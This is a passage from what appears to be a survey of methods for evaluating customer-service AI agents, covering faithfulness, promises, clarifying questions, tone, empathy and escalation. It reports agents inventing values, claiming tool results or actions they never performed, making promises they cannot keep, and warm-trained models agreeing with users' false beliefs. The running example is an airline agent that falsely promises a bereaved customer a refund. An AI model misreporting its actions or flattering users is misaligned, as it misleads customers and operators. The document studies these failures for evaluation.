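Adding one instruction cut the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the agent to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Telling the agent to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the share only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that agents invent values largely because their instructions offer no alternative to answering. The status instruction was less effective with CrewAI's prompt, where it cut the share from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the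 subject areas that the researchers had held back for testing.

Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the study can't show how often the instruction makes an agent reject a usable one. An operator can also fix the problem in the software by having it return an error whenever the requested value is missing or unreadable.

The software that runs the agent can also cause false reports. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test software allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run before executing the call, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this software but in 93.5% with standard function calling. The τ²-bench airline policy, which *Willful Disobedience* quotes, guards against such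 false reports by forbidding the agent to reply to the user and call a tool at the same time.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

"I'll remind you tomorrow" can be false when the agent writes it, because many agents run only when the user sends a message. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They describe three ways in which this happens:

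- The agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises an email but cannot send one.
- The action falls at a time when the agent won't be running, and it has no way to schedule it.
- Someone else has to act, as in "a colleague will call you back", and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

If the agent promises to do something and has a suitable tool but doesn't call it in the same turn, the promise is possible to keep but "unanchored". A reply such as "Done! Reminder set" is a false action claim if the agent made no call to set the reminder.

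A grader can check a promise as soon as the agent makes it, using only the reply, the turn's tool calls and a list of what the agent can do. Tang and colleagues first have a language model extract the promises without seeing that list, so that the list can't influence which promises it finds. Fixed rules then determine whether each promise is possible and whether the agent made a call that would fulfil it. The rules check only the kind of call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

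The researchers tested this on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. Four small open models with no tools made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and a false action claim in another 8.7%, for a combined failure rate of 45.9%. The checker tends to flag too much, and after a correction based on human labels the combined rate is at least 31.5%. Failure rates differed greatly by type of request, with 12% for requests from a customer-support dataset and 82% for requests to remember something for next time.

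GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. The same model judged the replies, including its own, but the difference is too large for that to be a likely explanation. Empty promises are mainly a risk for operators that run small models to save money.

Tang and colleagues compared three remedies for the small models. The first adds to the prompt a few facts about what the agent can do after the conversation. The second adds rules, such as never promising an action without scheduling it. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite the flagged ones. The table gives each remedy's change in percentage points. "Needless refusals" are cases where the agent declined to do something it could have done.

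| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduling tool | Needless refusals, with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Rules in the prompt | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking replies and rewriting the faulty ones looks best, but its advantage may be partly an artefact because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so if the agent failed to set a reminder, the new reply no longer promises one, but the customer still doesn't get it.

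The airline's agent promised the bereaved customer $455 within three days. A checker given only a list of the agent's tools might accept this promise if the list included a refund tool. A checker also given the policy could detect that no one at the airline can keep the promise. The agent could have offered to ask a colleague to approve a refund of $420, but that offer would also have been unanchored unless the agent transferred the conversation or filed a request.

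## Relevance, completeness and the effort asked of the user

An agent can report its data accurately, describe its actions truthfully and promise only what it can do, yet still be of little use. It may answer a question the customer didn't ask, ignore a stated preference, or ask for a booking code it already has.

### Whether the reply answers the user

A reply is relevant if it addresses what the user asked. This is a weak test on its own, because a reply that answers only one of three questions is still relevant. Cao and colleagues therefore score question fulfilment, which requires the agent to answer every direct question or explain why it can't. They also score intent adherence, which requires the agent to respect the user's stated preferences and correctly interpret what the user says. If a customer wants the cheapest morning flight and asks whether a dog can travel in the cabin, an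 agent that books a cheaper evening flight fails on intent adherence, and if it never mentions the dog, it also fails on question fulfilment.

An agent is consistent across turns if it keeps to what it and the user have already established. This is hard to score because the grader has to know which statements still apply. In their survey of multi-turn interaction, Zhang and colleagues note that users add details, introduce new constraints and revise earlier ones.

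*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), a study of a deployed agent that shows users tables of flights, uses fixed rules to determine which flights a request covers. A new filter, such as "only morning departures", narrows the current table. If the user refers to an earlier table, the agent has to restore it without the filters added since. If the user raises a price limit, the agent has to apply the new limit to the table from which it calculated the old one. Without such rules, two graders could reasonably disagree about whether the new limit covers all flights or only the morning ones.

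Users also digress. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) measure "recovery", or how often an agent tries to return to an unfinished task after small talk, and whether the user follows. Later requests seem to be harder even without digressions. Every model tested in *ToolTurns* (2026) had lower success scores on follow-ups than on the initial request.

### Counting turns and tokens

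Cao and colleagues define two measures that software can calculate from the log:

user burden = number of messages the user sends

verbosity = total tokens in the agent's messages / number of those messages

These are their results for three models on τ-bench's airline tasks. An LLM judge scored preferences and questions. The last column is the average number of expected actions the agent failed to take.

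| Model | User burden | Verbosity | Preferences respected | Questions answered | Actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.27 | 131 | 97% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 4.58 | 63 | 91% | 92% | 0.70 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5.76 | 91 | 74% | 99% | 0.28 |

Kimi's messages were half as long as GPT-5's and its users needed fewer turns, although Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's long messages save the user follow-up turns. Kimi's users may have had less to do partly because Kimi did less for them, since it missed more than twice as many expected actions as either of the other models. Mistral answered nearly every question, but the judge found its data faithful in only 45% of airline conversations, so a high score for question fulfilment doesn't mean the answers were right.

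Agents that write longer messages don't necessarily have longer conversations. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, GPT-4o wrote the longest replies but had relatively short conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest replies in some of the longest conversations. Neither message length nor conversation length reliably indicated progress towards resolving the complaint.

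A fixed limit on length can therefore do harm. The rubric that Gao and colleagues use for general dialogue quality gives zero to any overly long reply, such as one of three or more sentences. An honest reply to the bereaved customer would have to offer condolences, explain that a human must approve the refund, and say that the refund would be $420 and take seven days. If that reply took three sentences, it could get the same zero as the agent's false promise of $455.

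The User Effort Score in *MM-tau-p²* (2026) is more selective, counting only the user's repetitions, corrections and restatements, such as "No, I said Boston". All these counts depend on who plays the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users put more information into each message and take fewer turns than people do. Tests with simulated users therefore probably underestimate user burden.

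### How much an extra turn costs

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, estimated how much an extra turn matters compared with an extra tool call. They work at Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and tested 24 models on 58 booking tasks. Because complicated bookings naturally take longer, they had people play the agent in each task and used the median number of turns and tool calls as a reference. Their score penalises only the excess:

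U = s × 0.884^(excess tool calls) × 0.783^(excess turns)

Here s is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. To set the two constants, raters compared pairs of successful conversations about the same task and chose the more efficient one. By this estimate, an extra turn counts against a conversation about twice as much as an extra tool call, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.0 times.

The formula can rate an agent that gave its user nothing extra to write below one that did. In one conversation, the user twice told the agent to handle the booking itself, but the agent asked about the same address three times. It took seven excess turns, made one excess tool call and scores about 0.16. Another agent took no excess turns but made 18 excess tool calls, partly because it searched for the wrong places before using the destination the user had given. It scores about 0.11.

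The formula is more reliable for turns than for tool calls. On tasks that Han and colleagues had not used to set the constants, it agreed with the raters on 90.6% of pairs that differed in turns, but only 50% of pairs that differed in tool calls alone. It also did little better than chance when the difference was three turns or fewer (58% of 12 pairs). Most of the ratings came from one person reading transcripts, so real customers might weigh turns and tool calls differently.

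Even so, the measure can distinguish between agents with similar success rates. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on efficiency. Han and colleagues warn that such a score could discourage agents from asking useful questions. Scoring failures as zero reduces this risk, but an agent that guesses correctly still scores higher than one that takes an extra turn to ask.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

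*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. In a typical ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two messages with that subject. Agents were instructed to ask when a request was unclear, but the 11 models made a write call without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these cases are debatable, as human annotators agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

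A check of the end state can miss cases where the agent guessed what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes a review of 78 runs in which an agent reached the correct end state on a task designed to need clarification. In 69 of them, the agent had chosen an item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

An agent that asked about everything would never have to guess, but it would tire its users. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, therefore reports both the share of vague requests on which the agent asks and how often it correctly decides whether to ask, across vague and complete requests. If half the requests were complete, an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The trained agent scored 85.6% and 84.0%.

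To score a single question, a grader can check four things:

- **Whether the agent needed the answer.** If every plausible answer leads to the same action, the question wastes a turn.
- **Whether a tool could have supplied it.** The airline's agent needs the purchase date to apply the 24-hour rule, but the booking already shows it.
- **Whether the user had already given it.** *LHAW* (2026) has an LLM judge flag repeated questions and questions about information in the original request.
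- **Whether the user could answer it.** *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, treats this separately from how much the missing information affects success. A traveller may know when they want to fly but not their ticket's fare code.

The question "Shall I ask a colleague to approve a $420 refund?" would pass all four checks. It requires one more turn from the bereaved customer and could have prevented the false promise.

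Agents often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The 53% probably includes some useful questions, because agents often asked for confirmation when the user had requested a review before the agent acted. Graders should count confirmations before write calls separately from repeated questions.

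In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmations cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models but lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't simulate the conversation after the agent asks a question, so some of the incomplete tasks might have succeeded once the user replied.

### Quality over a long conversation

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) tested whether replies get worse as a conversation goes on. The study used a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract with a scripted character. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote an alternative to each of the character's 23 replies. Thirty-eight people each judged about half the turns, choosing the better reply in each pair and rating both on several qualities, including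 overall quality from 1 to 5.

A regression gave the average change in overall quality per turn:

human-written replies: +0.027

model-written replies: +0.027 − 0.029 = −0.002

From the first turn to the last, this amounts to a rise of about 0.6 points for the human-written replies and a fall of about 0.04 for the model's. Lu and colleagues describe the model's quality as degrading, but by these figures it stayed almost level. The gap widened significantly (p = 0.001), almost entirely because the human-written replies improved. Raters' direct choices also show no clear decline in the model's replies. Most raters preferred the human-written reply at 20 of the 23 turns, but this preference did not grow significantly over the conversation.

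The design favoured the human-written replies because the user's lines were fixed and had to follow on from them. However, the model also made some real errors, such as offering a 14% discount late in the negotiation, when the two sides were discussing how far to limit a price increase.

Lu and colleagues then had an LLM judge rate replies in three other scenarios, each with more than 30 turns. The human-written replies improved by 0.019 points per turn, while the model's again stayed almost level. The gap between them grew by 0.017 points per turn, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067).

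The study used one small model without tools, so it is weak evidence of how current agents handle long service conversations. Its comparison with human-written replies is still useful, because the model's level scores would have looked reassuring without it. For an agent that reports data, the number of turns may also matter less than the amount of data. As its title indicates, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* links the loss of accuracy to larger tables instead of longer conversations.

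### What users value and what benchmarks score

In *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue*, Marconi, Longo and Cabitza (2026) reviewed 125 studies of how people judge conversational agents and found three layers of qualities. The core layer is practical and covers whether the agent is easy to use, solves the problem and handles conversation competently. A social layer includes warmth and good timing, and a third covers transparency, accessibility and fairness. When the agent fails at the user's task, the other qualities become secondary.

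A competent conversational agent can recover from misunderstandings. Users often still find an agent helpful if it admits that it hasn't understood and offers a way forward, such as other ways to phrase the request. They rate it lower if it gives an answer that is probably wrong or just repeats itself. The review also supports treating length with caution, because short replies help with simple commands and voice systems, but shortening a conversation doesn't consistently improve users' ratings.

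Marconi and colleagues did not aim to find every relevant study, and one person did the coding. They did not count how often each quality appeared, so they can't rank the qualities. Many of the studies also used questionnaires, in which users rate qualities from the researchers' list instead of naming their own.

Benchmarks cover the practical qualities best:

| What users value | Examples of benchmark measures |
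|---|---|
| Solving the problem | End state in τ-bench |
| Ease and conciseness | User burden and verbosity |
| Recovery from misunderstandings | Share of errors corrected, in *MM-tau-p²* |
| Warmth | Emotional tone, in many LLM judges' rubrics |
| Good timing | Interruptions and silences, in *EVA-Bench* |
| Transparency | Partly covered by data and policy faithfulness |
| Accessibility and fairness | Varied accents in τ-Voice |

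Faithfulness covers only part of transparency, because it tests whether an explanation is true and not whether the user received one or understood it.

A benchmark can also include the right qualities but weight them badly. *SAGE* (2026), which tests service agents for phone packages, gives 25% of its chat-quality score to human-like, emotionally suitable wording and the same weight to accuracy and relevance. A reply with the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance but full marks elsewhere would still score at least 75 out of 100. This conflicts with the review's finding that human-like touches don't make up for poor performance on the task.

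Fairness is the largest gap in the table, but operators can measure part of it with data they already have. Cao and colleagues warn that an agent may demand extra verification from some groups of users, although they don't test this. An operator could compare user burden between customers who made the same request, for example those writing in their first language and those writing in their second.

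## Tone and empathy

Users also judge an agent by how it speaks to them. Evaluators often record this as a single score for "tone", which mixes qualities that can vary independently. For example, an agent's reply to a grieving customer can be polite but fail to acknowledge the grief.

### Five qualities behind one score

| Quality | Question for the grader | A reply to the bereaved customer that fails |
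|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Is the wording courteous? | "You'll have to wait like everyone else." |
| Professionalism | Does it sound like competent staff? | "Ugh, that totally sucks!" |
| Empathy | Does the agent recognise what the customer is going through? | "Thank you for contacting us. What is your booking code?" |
| Fit with the customer's mood | Does the wording suit how the customer feels now? | More condolences after the customer has asked to get on with it |
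| Fit with the operator's style | Does it follow the company's style guide? | "Dear Sir or Madam", when the guide asks for first names |

A grader can judge politeness and professionalism from the reply alone. To judge empathy and mood, the grader also needs the customer's messages, and to judge whether the reply follows the operator's style, the style guide.

Tact, meaning what a writer chooses to mention, is distinct from politeness. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, collected more than 600 emails by people and language models from a game about awkward workplace situations. In one, a personnel officer has to refuse a new employee a private office. Some emails reminded the employee that he was already earning more than in his last job, which the researchers considered tactless. Weaker LLM judges preferred emails with this reminder, while stronger judges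 preferred emails without it. Politeness scores did not separate the two groups of judges as well as tact scores did, so a judge that can recognise courtesy may still miss a hurtful remark.

### Yes/no forms and rating scales

Contact centres have long used quality forms to score their human staff. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" as a typical question. Human reviewers usually read less than 5% of conversations, whereas an LLM judge can read them all. In the system tested in the paper, the judge answers each question yes or no, gives its confidence from 0 to 100, and writes coaching notes.

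Two graders could easily disagree about what counts as acknowledging a concern, so a form needs sub-criteria. For a bereaved customer, an airline might allow a "yes" only if the agent:

- mentions the death;
- does so before turning to the booking;
- asks for no details about the death that the airline doesn't need.

A rating scale records degrees of tone and empathy. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model rate each paragraph of an email from 1 to 7 for empathy, formality and tact, then averaged the paragraphs. Averaging can hide a single bad paragraph. An email with three paragraphs rated 6 and one rated 1 averages 4.75, which looks acceptable even if the low-rated paragraph is insulting.

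Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, used a five-point scale to score how chatbots recover from errors. Their rubric has separate scores for whether the tone suits the task, sounds natural and is appropriate. Replies from a chatbot with instructions on personality and tone earned 76.7% of the available points, compared with 48.9% for replies from a chatbot without them. This is weak evidence that the instructions work, because there were only four conversations in each condition, language models did all the grading, and the graders received different guidance for the two conditions. The rubric is still a useful example of how to score different aspects of tone separately.

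Yes/no questions are easier to apply consistently and show more clearly what to fix, but a scale can better distinguish a good reply from an adequate one if graders use its full range.

### When every agent gets full marks

In one 2026 study, every agent scored 1.00 for appropriate tone, a ceiling effect that meant the measure could not distinguish between them. The emails in Nguyen and colleagues' study suggest a reason. Those written by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while those written by people varied much more and were sometimes curt or dismissive. A form used to identify rude employees may therefore find almost no faults in a language model's tone.

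An agent that gets the tone right in all 50 test conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If every agent gets a perfect tone score, including that score in a weighted total also narrows the differences between them. For example, if tone counts for a quarter of the total, two agents that differ by 20 points on everything else will differ by only 15 overall.

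Harder conversations give agents more chances to fail. An upset customer may reject a standard apology, and a long conversation can show that an agent repeats "I understand your frustration" in every message. Pairwise comparison, in which a grader chooses the better of two replies, can reveal differences even when both replies are good.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people give very different absolute ratings for empathy but tend to agree on which of two replies is more empathetic. When the researchers compared several automatic graders with these human rankings, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 80% of pairs, GPT-4o on 78%, and SocioT Warmth, an older measure, on only 31%. SocioT Warmth calculates how much more likely a text is to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said", so it measures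 whether the language sounds intimate rather than empathy itself.

Nguyen and colleagues turned pairwise choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which is best known from chess. If emails A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that a judge prefers A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if it chose B, and K sets the size of the change. An email rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they avoid the ceiling, but they show only which email is better, not whether either is good enough. They also depend on the judge, and even the strongest models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.5 when judging whether an email had achieved its purpose.

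### τ-Emotion-Bench: customers who may walk out

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests conversational agents with emotional customers in 580 tasks across ten domains, including airlines, shops, telecoms and banking. It follows the design of τ-bench, but the simulated user also receives an instruction describing its emotional state. The 22 emotions belong to five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. Each emotion can be combined with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which gives 594 possible conditions.

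The user's emotion stays the same throughout a conversation, but the user still reacts to what the agent does. If the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions or makes too little progress, the user can leave dissatisfied, and the agent scores −1 even if it could have completed the task later. This happened in 7.5% of the 7,048 conversations that Singh and colleagues generated to collect training data. Frustrated and exasperated users accounted for about 21% of these walkouts but only 12% of other failures.

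The results depend heavily on which model plays the customer. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, the best agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which succeeded in 55.9% of attempts and solved 32.2% of tasks in all three attempts. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, DeepSeek's success rate rose to 77.5%, but GLM-5.3 was best, succeeding in 78.6% of attempts and solving 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts. To measure how much the customers' emotions affected the agents, an evaluator would also have to run the emotionally neutral version of each task, which the benchmark provides.

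Singh and colleagues then compared conversations with and without empathetic language from the agent. When the user's emotion was in the enjoyment family, task success was lower with empathetic language in every group of models. The same was true of fear in most groups, while results for disgust were mixed. Task success was slightly higher with empathetic language in several settings, mainly when users were sad. In every group, agents asked more follow-up questions when they used empathetic language. Singh and colleagues suggest that empathy can lengthen a conversation without advancing the task, and recommend acknowledging the user's feelings without adding unnecessary turns.

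This link is a correlation, and there are other plausible explanations for it:

- An agent may apologise more because the conversation is already going badly.
- Frightened and happy users bring different tasks, because a language model chose each user's emotion to suit the request.
- The benchmark lets users leave over unnecessary questions, so agents that ask more of them are likely to score lower by design.

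An experiment would have to run the same agent on the same tasks, with and without an instruction to show empathy.

Lack of empathy was rarely the problem in 6,961 failed conversations conducted by eight models, most of them small. An LLM judge classified the faults in these conversations. Emotional neglect made up less than 1.7% of the faults, while missing or unnecessary actions made up 25–36%, depending on the domain. An operator whose agent does badly with upset customers should therefore check whether it takes the right actions before changing how it apologizes.

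Singh and colleagues also trained small models on 1,958 successful conversations in which the user had not walked out. This raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B from 24.4% to 38.1%. They suggest the model learned to look things up instead of asking the user, but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

### Does training for warmth cause errors?

An agent's tone may also affect its accuracy. People often soften bad news to spare someone's feelings, and a model trained to sound warm might learn to do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

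The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points.

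The increase was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warmer models were more likely to agree with it. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, but the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

To check that warmth and not the extra training caused the increase in errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

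Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this conclusion in October 2026. They trained three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. If warmth causes the errors, the original replies should do less damage. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used:

| Model | Misconceptions: original / warm | Trivia: original / warm | Medicine: original / warm |
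|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

The two studies can both be right. Shi and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, which may get worse after almost any retraining, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style control on much larger models. The reply is also weaker evidence about agreement with false beliefs. All three of its models agreed with the user at least 93% of the time on its agreement test before any retraining, so warmth could not raise that rate much.

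Most operators set an agent's tone through its instructions rather than by retraining the model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also increased errors, but by less than retraining did and not consistently. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided this loss. An operator can check its own agent for such a loss by running the same accuracy tests with and without the tone instruction.

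A customer's emotion can also make a model less accurate. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A customer-service agent would make a similar mistake if it answered the bereaved customer's refund request with the number of a grief helpline. All these models are small or date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

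### Do scores change with the speaker's identity?

A quality score should depend on what an employee or agent did, not on their name. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested this with 18 language models and 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts. They changed one detail at a time, such as the employee's name, and had each model score both versions. Another language model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Their main measure is

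flip rate = pairs with different yes/no verdicts / all pairs compared

Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Cues in the employee's language, such as a few Spanish words or a religious phrase, persistently caused differences. Larger models were generally more consistent, but more accurate models were not necessarily fairer. Telling the judge to be fair helped only a little.

The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it can't distinguish bias from inconsistency. If changing a name flips ten verdicts in 100, all ten might favour the same name, or five might favour each. An operator should also report the direction of the changes and score some unchanged transcripts twice to see how often the verdict flips anyway.

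Information about past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. The same could happen when an operator compares two versions of its agent, so the judge shouldn't be told which version is new.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also varied politeness, formality and the strength of empathy, for example by replacing "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". They treat any resulting change of verdict as unfair. This makes sense for a question such as whether the employee checked the customer's identity, but less sense for a question about empathy, where the wording is part of what the form is meant to measure.

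### The cancelled-flight reply

The airline agent's reply to the bereaved customer falsely claimed a cancellation and promised $455, but it meets all three sub-criteria on the invented form. It opens with condolences, asks no intrusive questions, and is polite and professional. The customer thanked the agent for it.

The false promise also made it easier for the agent to sound kind, because it had no bad news to give. An honest agent would have had to tell a grieving person about the bag fee and the need for approval. A judge comparing the two replies on tone alone might well prefer the false one. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing tone only among replies that have passed the checks on facts and actions.

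## Escalation: handing the conversation to a person

Kind and truthful wording would not have been enough for the bereaved customer, because the airline lets only a human approve a refund more than 24 hours after booking. The agent should have escalated to a member of staff. An agent faces this choice at every turn, even if it never considers it explicitly, and it can make two kinds of error:

| | The agent escalates | The agent carries on alone |
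|---|---|---|
| A human is needed | Correct handover | Missed handover |
| No human is needed | Needless handover | Correctly handled alone |

A missed handover leaves the customer with an agent that can't solve the problem or isn't allowed to. A needless one takes up staff time and makes the customer wait for help the agent could have given at once. An evaluator has to count both errors, because an agent could avoid every missed handover by always escalating, or every needless one by never escalating.

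### Was a handover warranted, and did one happen?

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a method for turning a written policy into a small program that queries a language model with narrow questions. One of the test tasks consists of 371 customer-support dialogues. Under the task's policy, a handover is warranted when the user raises the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request or complaining that nothing has worked counts as raising it again, but a turn that adds a new constraint, a new question or information that changes the situation does not. The agent has escalated if its final reply connects the user with a human.

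An example program in the paper asks the model these questions separately. The model reads the whole conversation to decide whether a handover was warranted, but only the agent's last reply to decide whether one happened. A line of code then compares the two answers and returns "True" if they match. An operator should keep both answers, because "False" alone doesn't show whether the agent missed a handover or made a needless one.

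The term "handover" also needs a definition. The example program accepts a live transfer, a support ticket that a specialist will handle, a message that a human will get in touch, or a link to a live chat with staff. It rejects an apology, as well as a phone number or email address that leaves the user to make contact. If the reply only promises that a human will get in touch, a grader should also check that the agent filed the request.

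It is harder to judge whether a handover was warranted. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The customer asks again after seeing that the tracking page lists the parcel as delivered and signed for, and a third time after checking with the neighbours. The second request doesn't count as a repetition because the tracking information changed the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery, so the correct label is that no handover was warranted. An early version of the program counted three requests and marked the agent wrong for not handing over. Many customers would probably also think a handover was warranted.

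The 286 dialogues in the test set are spread almost evenly over the four cells of the table above, with 74 correct handovers, 73 correctly handled alone, 69 missed handovers and 70 needless ones. Answering "True" every time would score 51%. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored 56% when it received the whole policy in one prompt and 82% when it answered the program's questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 69% to 95%. These gains come from both splitting the question and improving the wording, since the method does both. Better wording of a single prompt alone raised Gemini to 86%.

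This policy allows escalation on only one ground, and the bereaved customer would not meet it after asking once. Whether a handover is warranted depends only on the operator's own rules, so the operator has to write down every ground it recognises. An airline's list might include refunds that need approval, requests to speak to a person, and signs that a customer is vulnerable.

### Why the containment rate rewards missed handovers

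Operators often report the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human taking over. It is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which conversations needed a human. Suppose two agents each handle the same 1,000 conversations, 80 of which warrant a human:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 120 | 40 |
| Correct handovers | 64 | 32 |
| Needless handovers | 56 | 8 |
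| Missed handovers | 16 | 48 |
| Precision (correct / all handovers) | 53% | 80% |
| Recall (correct / warranted) | 80% | 40% |
| Containment rate | 88% | 96% |

Agent B has the higher containment rate but misses three times as many handovers. Containment rises by the same amount whether an agent avoids a needless handover or misses a necessary one. A perfect agent would escalate only the 80 conversations that need a person and score 92%. Any agent that scores higher must have missed necessary handovers, and one that never escalates scores 100% while missing all 80.

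Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the two agents because it counts missed and needless handovers equally. Agent A makes the right decision in 928 of the 1,000 conversations and agent B in 944, mainly because 920 need no human. Agent B makes 48 fewer needless handovers than agent A but misses 32 more necessary ones, so agent A is better whenever a missed handover does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless one.

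### Precision and recall in a bank's triage agent

The British bank NatWest has reported both precision and recall. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that questions customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate model flags conversations that the agent should not continue, for example because the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. It then directs the customer to a more suitable channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Mazza and Levi's example program would not count giving the customer a phone number as a handover.

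Precision and recall were both above 90% in all the main handover scenarios. But the researchers tested the model with a set of trigger phrases, and a customer in distress may never use one. They don't give the number of test messages or the share that needed a handover. If half the messages needed one, and precision and recall were both exactly 90%, the same error rates on the 1,000 conversations above would give a precision of 44%.

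Atreya and colleagues compared an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, with the bank's experts on yes/no questions about the conversations. The two agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria such as compliance and factual accuracy, according to the paper's conclusion (its results section gives 79–92%). On empathy and on whether the conversation was likely to frustrate the customer, they agreed only about 60% of the time, which can be little better than chance for such questions. An operator that escalates when customers become frustrated should therefore have people check a sample of the conversations before it relies on a judge to find missed handovers.

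### How likely must the need for a human be?

An agent is rarely certain that a conversation needs a human, so it needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that a human is needed, C_missed the cost of a missed handover, and C_needless the cost of a needless one. If the agent carries on alone, the expected cost is p × C_missed. If it escalates, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_needless. Escalating is cheaper when

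p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_needless

which rearranges to

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

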